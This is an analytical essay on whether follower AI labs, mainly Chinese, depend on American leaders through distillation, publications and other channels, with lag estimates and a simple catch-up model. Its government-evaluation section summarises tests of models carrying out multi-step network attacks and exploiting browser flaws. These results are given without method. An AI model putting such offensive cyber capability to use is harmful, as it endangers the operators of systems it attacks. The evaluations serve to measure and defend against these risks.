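# Do following AI labs depend on the leaders they copy?

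## The argument that followers depend on leaders

A large language model is a program that writes text and computer code after training on large amounts of text. A few companies build the most capable models, and other developers release models of similar ability some months later. Leaders are the developers whose best model is at or near the highest measured capability at a given time. A follower is a developer whose best model reaches a capability only after a leader has shown it, and the follower's lag is the time between the two.

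Some researchers and commentators think that followers advance mainly by copying. Followers read the leaders' papers, train on what the leaders' models write, hire the leaders' staff, start from models that leaders have published, and learn from each launch what is possible. If that is how they advance, slowing the leaders would slow the followers too. In October 2026, The Economist compared Chinese developers to a water-skier towed by an American speedboat, in an article that the Hindustan Times also carried. The skier may at moments move faster than the boat but never gets past it. The rope in this comparison is mostly distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher).

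The idea matters to policy because the usual objection to slowing AI development for safety is that China would carry on. In the summer of 2026, mtslive's newsletter essay *America First* argued instead that if Chinese progress slows when American progress does, the United States could slow the whole field without a treaty.

### The premises and the rival view

Set out in steps, the argument is short.

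1. Followers advance mainly through channels that leaders feed.
2. Those channels carry less when leaders slow down.
3. So followers slow down too.

The disagreement is over whether followers' progress comes mainly from copying, since nobody in this debate denies that they copy some things and invent others. The Economist grants that much of China's progress is home-grown, and adds that more than half of the world's top AI researchers, judging by papers at the field's main conference, are of Chinese origin. It is hard to measure how much comes from copying and how much from invention. *America First* admits that its evidence is mostly "a few interesting tweets", and calls for measuring how much of each new model from outside the United States derives from what American models can publicly do.

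"Slow down" can also mean more than one thing. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, an analysis from December 2026, separates two policies. A government could limit the computing power that leaders use, or their use of AI to automate AI research, and then leaders would discover less. Or it could make leaders hold finished models back for longer while they test them, in which case leaders would keep learning at the same rate but followers would have only older models to draw on. A release delay would cut followers off from a new model's outputs while it lasted, but would do little to stop researchers from changing jobs. The effect of a slowdown might take a while to appear, because a follower some months behind would still have those months of the leaders' work to absorb.

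The rival view assumes that followers would keep their speed if the leaders slowed down. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, supports slowing down, but only by as much as American companies lead China. Beyond that, he writes, "(unpaced) CCP-associated projects will pull ahead", where CCP means the Chinese Communist Party. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* opens with this passage. David Sacks, until recently the White House's AI czar, took a harder line. He put the lead at six to nine months and said that "every month counts", as quoted in 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. On this view, each month of delay uses up a month of the lead, and the followers move ahead once it is gone.

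These positions contradict each other less than they seem to, because a follower can slow down and still overtake. In an invented example, leaders gain 10 points of capability a year, and a follower keeps pace but would gain only 6 with nothing to copy. If the leaders slow to 8, the follower gradually slows to about 8 and stays behind, but if they slow to 4, it slows to about 6 and passes them. The follower slows down in both cases. Whether it also stays behind depends on how far the leaders slow and how fast it would advance with nothing to copy.

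A follower's own speed can also change, and some followers want to change it. Zhang Yiming, the founder of the Chinese internet company ByteDance, told his staff in July 2026 that the company would not use distillation. According to The Economist, he thought distillation could keep narrowing the gap with the leaders but would hardly help anyone pass them, and he accepted that ByteDance was falling behind by not using it. A lab that expects to stay behind the leaders for as long as it distills has a reason to stop.

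### The argument in 2023

The argument predates the dispute over distillation. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told the US Senate that regulation risked slowing American industry so much that China or someone else would move faster. Toner, Xiao and Ding (2023) replied that this fear was overblown in *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, an essay for *Foreign Affairs*. They wrote that Chinese language models lagged behind American ones and still relied heavily on reproducing and adjusting research from abroad. They compared the Chinese effort to a slower cyclist riding in the leaders' slipstream, and expected it to lose speed if innovation slowed elsewhere.

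Some of their evidence came from particular models. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence had drawn excited headlines in 2021 with WuDao 2.0, which had ten times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as OpenAI's GPT-3. The comparison was misleading because WuDao combined the predictions of several models, which inflated the count. Baidu used only prerecorded examples when it launched its answer to ChatGPT. The three researchers also found 17 Chinese models built with chips from the American firm Nvidia and three that used Chinese-made chips. In an interview the following year, EIG's *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy* (2024), Ding summed up the essay by saying that China was still "very much a fast follower".

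Some of this is out of date. The Chinese researchers whom Toner, Xiao and Ding interviewed said their country's models were at least two or three years behind, but current estimates put the lag in months. The shorter lag alone is not evidence against the argument, since better copying would shorten it just as better research would. The supposed mechanism has also changed. In 2023, followers were said to depend mainly on published research and imported chips, whereas writers in 2026 focus on the outputs of the leaders' models. The way developers build a model helps explain why outputs now matter so much.

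### How developers build a model, and what a follower can copy

The first stage is pre-training. The developer feeds a vast amount of text, much of it from the internet, through a network of parameters, also called weights, and makes the network predict the next word. Each error shifts the weights a little. By the end, the weights encode a good deal of grammar, fact and programming convention, but the model only continues whatever text it receives. The developer then fine-tunes the model by training it on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions with good answers or programming tasks with worked solutions, until it behaves like an assistant. The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the developer sets tasks whose results a computer can check, such as maths problems with known answers or code with tests. The model makes many attempts, and the developer adjusts the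 weights to make the successful ones more likely. Developers call everything after pre-training "post-training", and in practice they go back and forth between its parts.

All of it runs on compute, or computing power, which in practice means time on specialised chips. Leaders have quickly changed how they divide their compute. Qian cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training took about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and would take 55% by late 2026, while pre-training's share would fall from 67% to 7%.

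This shift matters for copying because a follower can take more from a leader's model at some stages than at others. Pre-training offers less to take, since Chinese and American developers already train on largely the same, mostly Western, internet. A follower can learn the recipe from papers, or skip the stage if someone has published a finished model's weights. Fine-tuning is the easiest stage to copy, because it needs good examples and a stronger model can write them. Reinforcement learning falls between the two. It is expensive because the model has to search for solutions and many attempts fail. But once a leader's model can solve a type of problem, anyone with access to it can collect its solutions and use them as fine-tuning examples, without running the search themselves.

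How far followers depend on leaders is disputed. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from a research institute that tracks AI progress, cites the researcher Nathan Lambert's point that a model that reasons well across many kinds of task typically needs large-scale reinforcement learning of its own, so a follower still has to build the training tasks and run them. Reuters reporters found a similar limit after reviewing more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other records. Their report, published in The Straits Times as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, says distillation can preserve selected skills in smaller, cheaper models but does not reproduce a leading model in full or remove the need for advanced chips.

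Followers cannot copy compute. They have to buy, rent or smuggle chips, and ChinaTalk repeats an estimate that the top American developers have roughly 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones. Developers use most of their compute on experiments to find out what works before a final training run, so a follower who already knows what works could in principle skip many of them. Epoch AI doubts that this saves much compute, because MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese followers, still use far more on experiments than on final training runs.

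### Five channels from leaders to followers

What followers get from leaders reaches them by five main routes.

- Proof of feasibility: a leader's launch shows that something can be done, so others pour effort into doing it with less fear of a dead end.
- Publications: leaders' papers, technical reports and blog posts describe methods that a follower can reproduce.
- Outputs: a follower collects the answers, code and reasoning that a leader's model produces and trains its own model on them.
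- People and leaks: researchers change employers and gossip, and spies or thieves may carry off methods or even a model's weights.
- Released weights: a developer publishes a trained model, and others run it, retrain it or study how it works.

ChinaTalk prefers the term "drafting" for the whole set, because "distillation" covers only the outputs and people use it loosely even for those. The term comes from cycling and recalls the slipstream image of 2023. ChinaTalk also counts as drafting a benefit that fits none of the five neatly. Leaders pay a premium for the newest datasets and reinforcement-learning environments (packaged tasks on which a model practises), and the sellers often offer the same goods more widely and far more cheaply some months later. A follower therefore gains from buying late, even if it never looks at a leader's model.

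Epoch AI argues that a channel helps a follower catch up only if it helps the follower more than the leader. Leaders also read followers' papers and hire their researchers, and a method that improves both sides' efficiency equally leaves a tenfold gap in compute unchanged. According to Epoch AI's essay, a developer with less compute can make up for it by finding better methods than the leaders, reproducing the leaders' methods, or training on the outputs of the leaders' models. Only finding better methods gives it a chance of passing the frontier, while the other two mainly bring it closer. Whether a follower depends on the leaders therefore also depends on which of these it uses.

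### Who leads and who follows in late 2026

Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, lead on most general measures. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests models, scores them on an Intelligence Index that combines knowledge work, coding, science and general questions. In the version launched on 27 October, 60% of the score comes from tests with private questions or held-back answers, which makes it harder for developers to train towards the test. Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places at launch. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took first place with 65 points (PYMNTS, *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra then took second, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 60 (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026).

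The Chinese followers include large technology companies (Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance, Baidu, Xiaomi) and younger firms such as DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Moonshot AI. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 on the same index in late November. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* describes it as both the best Chinese model and the best open-weight model, meaning one whose parameters the developer publishes for anyone to run and retrain. Not every Chinese model is open-weight, and Alibaba sells its newest large model, Qwen 4, only as a closed service. The American company Thinking Machines Lab has released a small open-weight model, Inkling 2 Mini, which scores 20, level with a small open-weight model from Alibaba. Europe also has followers, including the French company Mistral AI. Epoch AI places Mistral among the developers with relatively little compute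 and mentions it as a destination for researchers who leave OpenAI.

Other companies are harder to classify as leaders or followers, and the answer can change with the measure. In the last full week of November, Google's models took the top three places on Arena, a website where users vote on the answers of anonymous models, according to *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Meta's Muse Wonder was level on points with the third, and Claude Fable 5.2 came eighth. On Arena's separate board for building web pages, Claude Fable 5.2 came first. Alibaba's Qwen4 Max was ninth, three points behind OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol, which is not a statistically meaningful gap. Grok 4.7, from Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, was 29th on that board.

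Most writing on dependence nonetheless sets one country against another, which affects what the argument covers. An American law on frontier training could bind Thinking Machines or SpaceXAI directly, whatever they copy, but it would reach Moonshot only through the channels. Not everything flows towards China, either. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reported in July that prominent American developers were building products on Chinese open models.

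## How far behind followers are, and what the gap can show

A follower's distance behind the leaders can be expressed as a gap or a lag. The gap is the difference between their scores on the same day, in points or per cent. The lag is the number of months since the leaders' best model scored no higher than the follower's best model does now. When leaders improve quickly, a follower can be many points behind but only a few months late. When a test becomes too easy for everyone, scores bunch near the top and the gap shrinks, whether or not the lag does.

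Followers look very close to the leaders when the gap is measured in per cent, but less so when it is measured in months. Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that Stanford University's annual AI Index put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%. The Business Times, in *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026), reported an October estimate of 3% from Bloomberg Intelligence, down from about 15% earlier in the year. That estimate came from LiveBench, a leaderboard of questions and puzzles on which DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 points and Anthropic's best model 83.4. Estimates in months for the same year mostly fall between four and nine.

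### Epoch AI's index

The longest record comes from Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from more than 50 benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) into one score. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130, and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a gap of seven points equals six months.

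Epoch AI measures how far Chinese models trail American ones by taking the best Chinese model available on each day and finding the last date on which the best American model scored no higher. It counts models within one point of each other as level. From 2023 to about the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed by seven months on average. The lag ranged from four to 14 months and was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. At the end of the period, no Chinese model had yet passed OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025.

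A second comparison, between open-weight and closed models, overlaps heavily with the first because nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed. Epoch AI found that the best open models were four months and 8 points behind on average between January and late May 2026. The same analysis for January 2023 to October 2025 had found a three-month gap.

Those two figures for 2026 don't quite match. At 14 points a year, 8 points is nearly seven months of progress. The difference comes mostly from a lenient rule for deciding when a follower has caught up. Scores have margins of error, so Epoch AI recalculates the index many times from resampled results, and counts an open model as level with an older closed one if it scores higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. Requiring the open model to have the higher score outright increases the average lag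 from four months to six.

Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, shows how much the measured lag depends on the choice of comparison model. It scored 151.6, which falls between OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro, from early October 2025, at about 150 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from 18 November 2025, at about 153.5. Matching Kimi with GPT-5 Pro gives a lag of about six and a half months, and matching it with Gemini 3 Pro gives five. A follower's score usually falls between two leading models because labs release models in steps. In the newsletter analysis *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that the two methods err in opposite directions and prefers to fit a smooth line through each side's scores and compare the lines. Kimi's score is also uncertain, with a margin of error from 148.4 to 159.3, so even with fitted lines, a difference of a month or two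 between published lags means little.

The gap in points has also varied more than an average suggests. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a Washington think tank, estimates the gap from Epoch AI's chart at about 26 points in September 2023, 3 in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and 9 by November 2025. In a later comparison, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 163 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 158, a gap of 5 points.

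### Government evaluations

Both the American and the British government test Chinese models themselves, partly with questions that the developers have never seen. In the United States this is the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the Department of Commerce. Its method comes from exam design, where it goes by the name of item response theory. Each model i has a capability θᵢ, each question j has a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model answers correctly is

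p = 1 / (1 + e^(δⱼ − θᵢ))

CAISI estimates each model's capability and each question's difficulty by finding the values that best fit many models' right and wrong answers. A model has an even chance of answering a question correctly when its capability equals the question's difficulty. Testers therefore learn more about a strong model from a hard question than from an easy one, and they can place models on the same scale even if the models have not all taken the same tests. CAISI gives equal weight to cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

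In April 2026, CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, and found it about as capable as GPT-5, which was eight months old. On the tests DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro had looked level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. On CAISI's scale, V4 Pro scored 800 points, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999, and GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's newest model, scored 1,260. Each additional 200 points roughly triples a model's odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

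CAISI fixed its set of tests before it saw the results. It also ran V4 Pro on its own servers with the settings DeepSeek recommends, and reproduced one of the company's published scores to check its set-up. These steps should make it less likely that CAISI, an American agency, simply found what its government hoped to find. One might suspect such bias because President Trump's AI plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models, and its evaluations in 2025, including one of Kimi K2 Thinking, had also placed them behind American ones. Outsiders can't check its private tests as easily.

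CAISI's results also became more favourable to Chinese developers within a few months. Z.ai, formerly called Zhipu AI, released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated its overall capability on a par with that of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, a lag of six months. In cybersecurity it was on a par with Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, a lag of four months.

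The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reached a similar result on cybersecurity. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, reports a lag of four to seven months for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with the six to ten months the institute had measured through most of 2025. It used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 separate tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher, with five attempts per task for each model. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models from four months before at every level of difficulty, and V4 Pro matched a model five months older.

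The second kind of test was an attack on a whole simulated network. UK AISI describes one such network in detail. The attack has 32 steps, from first access to control, and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was a little under seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best at cyber attacks even when it was new. UK AISI gives these results less weight because it has only a few such networks, and because a model may stall from trouble sustaining a long task as well as from lack of skill. It also warns that the four-month lag up to February 2026 should not be taken as a forecast, since Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made unusually large jumps in April and followers had not yet shown that they could repeat them.

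UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested the next Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, in July (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). On the same 32-step attack, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest American models finished it in six and seven. On 41 recent flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing, the most serious thing an attacker can do, while the best models did so on 20 on average. These results suggest that K3 had improved on GLM-5.2 in a month but was still well short of the April models three months after they appeared.

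These findings may not apply to other skills. For capabilities in general, UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) used outside data to put open models' lag at four to eight months.

### Readings since October 2026

The newest figures conflict. Bloomberg Intelligence's record low of 3% dates from early October. Late in the year, 80,000 Hours wrote that China's best models score about as well across dozens of tests as American models did six and a half months earlier. A Tom's Hardware headline on 27 November said that Chinese models may fall behind by up to nine months. In November, the best Chinese model was 18 points behind the best American one on Artificial Analysis's revised index.

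People in the industry also disagree with the more optimistic comparisons. Epoch AI quotes Tang Jie, the chief executive of Zhipu AI, as saying that the gap may be widening. Zhang Chi, who worked on language models at ByteDance from 2025 to 2026 and now teaches at Peking University, has the same impression. In Into Asia's podcast interview *A Year Inside ByteDance's AI Lab*, he said that he relies on American coding tools for his research and finds the Chinese ones of no practical use. He also repeated a rumour that Google can fully train a model in three months, while ByteDance probably needs six.

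### Why scores can flatter followers

Zhang says Chinese models' scores don't match their usefulness because teams tune the models to the tests. At ByteDance, he said, team leaders were responsible for particular benchmarks, and a poor result would count against them. The scores then failed to carry over to real use. He knows about other Chinese companies only from friends, who describe the same habits. American developers surely tune to benchmarks too, but Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private tests, as one would expect if open developers did more of this tuning.

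Some of the detailed results from CAISI's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro show the pattern.

| Test | Questions public? | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | Yes | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 (competition mathematics) | Yes | 96% | 94% | 99% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | Yes | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | Yes | 32% (estimate) | 46% | 71% |
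| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | Mostly not | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | No | 44% | 60% | 78% |

On public science and mathematics questions, V4 Pro is within a few points of the American models Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5. On the two tests whose questions its developer could not easily study, it is 16 or 17 points behind Opus 4.6 and more than 30 behind GPT-5.5. GLM-5.2 showed a similar pattern in July. Z.ai described its coding ability as between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI measured it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

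Tuning is probably not the whole explanation. The hacking puzzles are public, and V4 Pro still does badly on them. They are also hard, as PortBench is, while the science and mathematics tests have become so easy that a weaker model has little room to fall behind. Because the tests differ in difficulty as well as secrecy, we cannot fully separate how much of the followers' good scores comes from practice on the questions and how much from easy tests. Either way, comparisons on old public benchmarks make followers look closer to the leaders than they are. LiveBench's 2.3-point gap and Artificial Analysis's 18-point gap may differ partly for this reason, since Artificial Analysis's index now relies on tests that are harder to train for.

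Distillation may add to the effect. Epoch AI's essay on followers suggests that a model trained on another's outputs is more likely to do well on the tests its developer had in mind but worse in general. OpenAI's "mini" models, which the essay treats as distilled from larger ones, often do worse on tasks that need a lot of factual recall.

Measured gaps can also be too short because leaders do not always release their most capable models, whether for safety, for commercial reasons or to keep rivals guessing. A public index cannot score a model that outsiders cannot use, so it misses the time between a leader first having a capability and releasing it. A few errors make the gap look too long. UK AISI thinks it slightly underrated the open models because it made no special effort to get the best out of them, and CAISI found that GLM-5.2's mathematics scores drop by 5 to 10% without a prompt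 that Z.ai supplies. These errors look small beside the difference between DeepSeek's figure of two months and CAISI's of eight.

### A simple model of catching up

Even if the lag has stayed at about four or six months for years, that doesn't necessarily show that followers depend on leaders. The argument for dependence is that the gap would otherwise drift. Economists met the same problem when they tried to explain why poorer countries grow in step with richer ones, and their model helps here.

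In 1966 Richard Nelson and Edmund Phelps proposed that a country's technology moves towards the best known technology at a speed proportional to the gap between them, and that better education raises that speed. Robert Barro and Xavier Sala-i-Martin gave a fuller account in 1997, in which leading countries invent and the others copy because copying is cheaper. Copying gets more expensive as fewer uncopied ideas remain, and in the long run the followers grow at the same rate as the leaders.

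A stripped-down version for AI developers needs only one equation. Let L be the leader's capability, rising by g points a year, and F the follower's. Then

dF/dt = s + c(L − F)

The left side is how fast the follower improves. On the right, s is its own speed, the progress it would make with nothing to copy. The other term is what it gains from copying, which grows with the gap because a follower far behind has more to copy and a better idea of where to look. The catch-up rate c is how much it gains per point of gap through all channels combined, from papers to poached staff.

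Now write D for the gap, L − F. The gap widens when the leader moves and narrows when the follower does, so

dD/dt = g − s − cD

The gap stops changing when the right-hand side is zero, which happens at

D = (g − s) / c

If the gap is wider than this, the follower copies fast enough to narrow it, and if it is smaller, the leader pulls further ahead. The gap therefore settles at this value as long as the follower copies something and would improve more slowly than the leader without copying. The follower then improves at the leader's speed, g, and its lag in time is the gap divided by g.

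This illustration uses invented values for s and c. The leader gains 15 points a year, close to Epoch AI's 14, and the follower is 5 points behind, about the gap SCSP gives between Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5. The follower therefore lags by a third of a year, or four months. Three quite different followers fit these numbers.

| Own speed (s) | Catch-up rate (c) | Points a year from copying | Steady gap | Lag |
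|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 15 | 5 points | 4 months |
| 5 | 2 | 10 | 5 points | 4 months |
| 10 | 1 | 5 | 5 points | 4 months |

The follower in the top row would make no progress without the leader, while the one in the bottom row makes two-thirds of its progress on its own. All three followers would look identical on a chart of benchmark scores, each a constant four months behind the leader. The measured lag alone therefore can't determine both unknowns in the equation.

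The gap can also stay constant when a follower copies nothing, if c is zero and the follower's own speed happens to be 15. This may be close to the real situation. Epoch AI's essay guesses, with little confidence, that the capability gap between American and Chinese developers has changed little because the gap in compute has changed little. If so, the capability gap is steady because both sides have bought chips at similar rates, and the followers might keep going much as before if the leaders stopped. A steady lag of a few months is therefore compatible with heavy dependence, light dependence or none, and other evidence is needed to tell which. SCSP, which wants tougher action against distillation, accepts that benchmark scores alone cannot distinguish a follower's own progress from what it gained by distilling.

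### What happens when a channel weakens

By the same equation, a policy that slows copying would widen the gap. Suppose better protection of the leaders' models halves the middle follower's catch-up rate from 2 to 1, while its own speed stays at 5. The steady gap would double to 10 points, and the lag would grow from four months to eight.

The follower slows down at first. Just after the change it gains 5 points a year by itself and 5 by copying, so 10 instead of 15. But as the gap widens there is more to copy, and its speed climbs back. In general the gap at time t is

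D(t) = D* + (D₀ − D*)e^(−ct)

where D₀ is the gap at the start and D* the new steady one. Here that gives a gap of about 8.2 points after one year and 9.3 after two, by which time the follower is improving at more than 14 points a year again. In the long run it moves at the leader's speed, only further back. A weaker channel lengthens the lag for good but slows the follower only for a while, which is a different thing from what happens if the leaders themselves slow down.

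A change like this could in principle reveal how dependent a follower is. Halving the catch-up rate doubles the steady gap in all three rows of the table, but the gap opens at different speeds. The wholly dependent follower's progress slows at once from 15 points a year to 7.5, while the follower with an own speed of 10 slows only to 12.5. After a year the gap would be about 8.9 points for the first and 7.0 for the second. That two-point difference is smaller than the margin of error on Kimi K2.6's score, which runs from 3 points below to nearly 8 above, so detecting it would take several models or several followers.

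Real followers face several changes at once, which makes the gap even harder to interpret. Tom's Hardware attributes the trouble of Chinese labs to export controls on chips, immature domestic chips and a crackdown on distillation. Chip controls mostly lower a follower's own speed, while a crackdown on distillation lowers its catch-up rate. Starting from the middle row, cutting the own speed from 5 to 0 widens the gap to 7.5 points, and so does cutting the catch-up rate from 2 to 1.33. Either change lengthens the lag from four months to six, so the lag alone can't show which one happened. But a follower whose own speed fell to 0 would depend on the leader completely, while one whose catch-up rate fell would still make a third of its progress alone.

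A cleaner test would compare two followers with similar chips, one of which gave up a single channel while the other kept it. ByteDance's decision not to use distillation comes close, if the company sticks to it, but ByteDance also differs from its rivals in size, staff and goals for its models.

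## How fast a breakthrough is repeated once others know it is possible

Knowing that a breakthrough is possible can speed up a leader's rivals even if they never read its papers or use its model. Epoch AI calls this the "four minute mile" effect. Roger Bannister first ran a mile in under four minutes in 1954, and others soon did the same.

Suppose a lab is deciding whether to spend $50 million on a new kind of training that would be worth $150 million if it worked. The project pays on average only if its chance of success is better than one in three. Before anyone has shown that the idea works, the lab's researchers might put the chance at one in five, so the lab spends the money elsewhere. After a leader's launch they might put it at four in five, with the remaining doubt mostly about their own skill, and the project looks worth funding. They also learn from the launch which competing ideas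 to drop. They have a score to aim for, so they can treat a poor first result as their own mistake and keep going. They can also argue more persuasively inside the company for chips and staff.

A launch usually reveals a little of the method as well as showing that a breakthrough is possible, so the effect of that knowledge alone is easiest to see where rivals already knew the method. GPT-3 was such a case, since it was largely a much bigger version of a model that OpenAI had already described. Ben Cottier tracked the spread of GPT-3 and eight similar models in Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (2022). He found that DeepMind and Google's AI labs already had the engineers, data and chips to build such a model, but had not yet grasped how useful these models were or how predictably they improved with size.

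### How long repeats have taken

| Demonstration | What outsiders knew of the method | First comparable results by others | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI, May 2020) | A detailed paper, but not the training software | DeepMind's Gopher, December 2020; Meta's deliberate replication OPT-175B, May 2022 | 7 months; 23 months |
| AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins (DeepMind, December 2020) | An outline of the design | RoseTTAFold, from academics, July 2021 (close, but weaker) | 7 months |
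| GPT-4 (OpenAI, March 2023) | Very little | Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, March 2024 | 12 months |
| o1-preview (OpenAI, September 2024) | The general approach, but no recipe | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 4 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6's hacking ability (Anthropic, February 2026) | Very little | Z.ai's GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 4 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability (Anthropic, April 2026) | Very little | OpenAI's GPT-5.5, April 2026; no follower by July | Same month; over 3 months |

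"Comparable" means something different in nearly every row. For GPT-4, it means scoring higher than GPT-4 on the scale that *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) built by combining results from 38 benchmarks. GPT-4 scores 1.60 on that scale, Anthropic's Claude 2 scores 1.40 and Claude 3 Opus scores 1.67. The 2026 rows are based on the results of American and British government tests.

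Calling RoseTTAFold "comparable" to AlphaFold 2 is generous. On a measure of how well a predicted protein shape matches the real one, AlphaFold 2 averaged 90.2% in the field's main competition and RoseTTAFold 80.3%, according to Epoch AI. RoseTTAFold's academic team knew roughly how AlphaFold 2 was built, including that it predicted the shape in one pass from sets of related protein sequences. They did not know the exact architecture or the training tricks until DeepMind published its paper, on the same day as theirs. So with an outline of the method and proof that the problem was solvable, a small team came most of the way to matching AlphaFold 2's accuracy in seven months. RoseTTAFold also used about half as much computation in training, which may explain some of the gap.

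The start and end dates of these intervals are also uncertain. Cottier thinks OpenAI held back the GPT-3 paper for about four months and DeepMind held back Gopher's for nine. Rivals may hear of a result before it is announced. A journalist seems to have described OpenAI's image generator DALL-E, or early work on it, 11 months before the company announced it. Counting from the announcement therefore makes some intervals look shorter than they were.

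Part of the interval between a breakthrough and its repetition is time when nobody was trying to repeat it. Meta published OPT-175B 23 months after GPT-3, but the project lasted 78 days, including 33 for the training run, and the paper appeared about four months later. Showing that something is possible mainly shortens the long wait before a project starts. It can shorten the project itself much less, because even a follower that knew the whole method on launch day would still need time to train a new model. Epoch AI assumes this would take three months.

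Knowing that something is possible also doesn't help much without the means to do it. EleutherAI, a collective of independent researchers, tried and failed to replicate GPT-3, even though a cloud company gave it free computing power. Cottier ranks publicity about GPT-3 first among the things that sped up its successors. He finds that the cost of compute held them back most, followed by a shortage of people who knew how to train such large models. He estimates that compute, including experiments, cost $49 million for GPT-3 and $6 million for OPT-175B, one of its successors. Much of the difference came from better chips and from software that others had released in the meantime.

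### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

The best-documented case of a breakthrough being repeated quickly began on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI announced o1-preview. The model wrote out a long chain of reasoning before it answered, and beat OpenAI's earlier models by a wide margin on mathematics and science. OpenAI disclosed that it had used large-scale reinforcement learning, and published charts showing that scores rose with more of this training and with more time spent reasoning. It did not disclose the algorithm, the training tasks or the model's size, and showed users only a summary of the reasoning. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* explains that the gain came from a new kind of training and did not need much more training compute. This made it feasible for labs with fewer chips to reproduce.

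DeepSeek had most of the parts by then. Earlier in 2024 it had published a cheaper form of reinforcement learning, called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The usual method trains a second model, about as large as the first, to predict how well an answer will score. GRPO does without the second model and compares answers with each other. The model writes a group of answers to one question, each answer i gets a reward rᵢ, and training makes the answer more or less likely in proportion to

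Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

Say the model writes 16 answers to a question and gets four right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer counts +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, every answer has the same reward and the model learns nothing from the question.

The method works only if the model can already solve some of the problems by luck, so DeepSeek needed a strong model to start from. It had one in DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024. According to Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1*, getting a base model that good, cheap and fast was most of the difficulty, and DeepSeek had developed most of R1's ingredients step by step during 2024.

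DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company first trained a version called R1-Zero with reinforcement learning alone, skipping the usual fine-tuning on worked examples. DeepSeek rewarded it only for a correct final answer in the required format. Over 10,400 training steps, its score on a hard American school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew much longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches, though nobody had given it examples of doing so. OpenAI had not disclosed that so simple a reward would be enough, so DeepSeek had to find this out itself.

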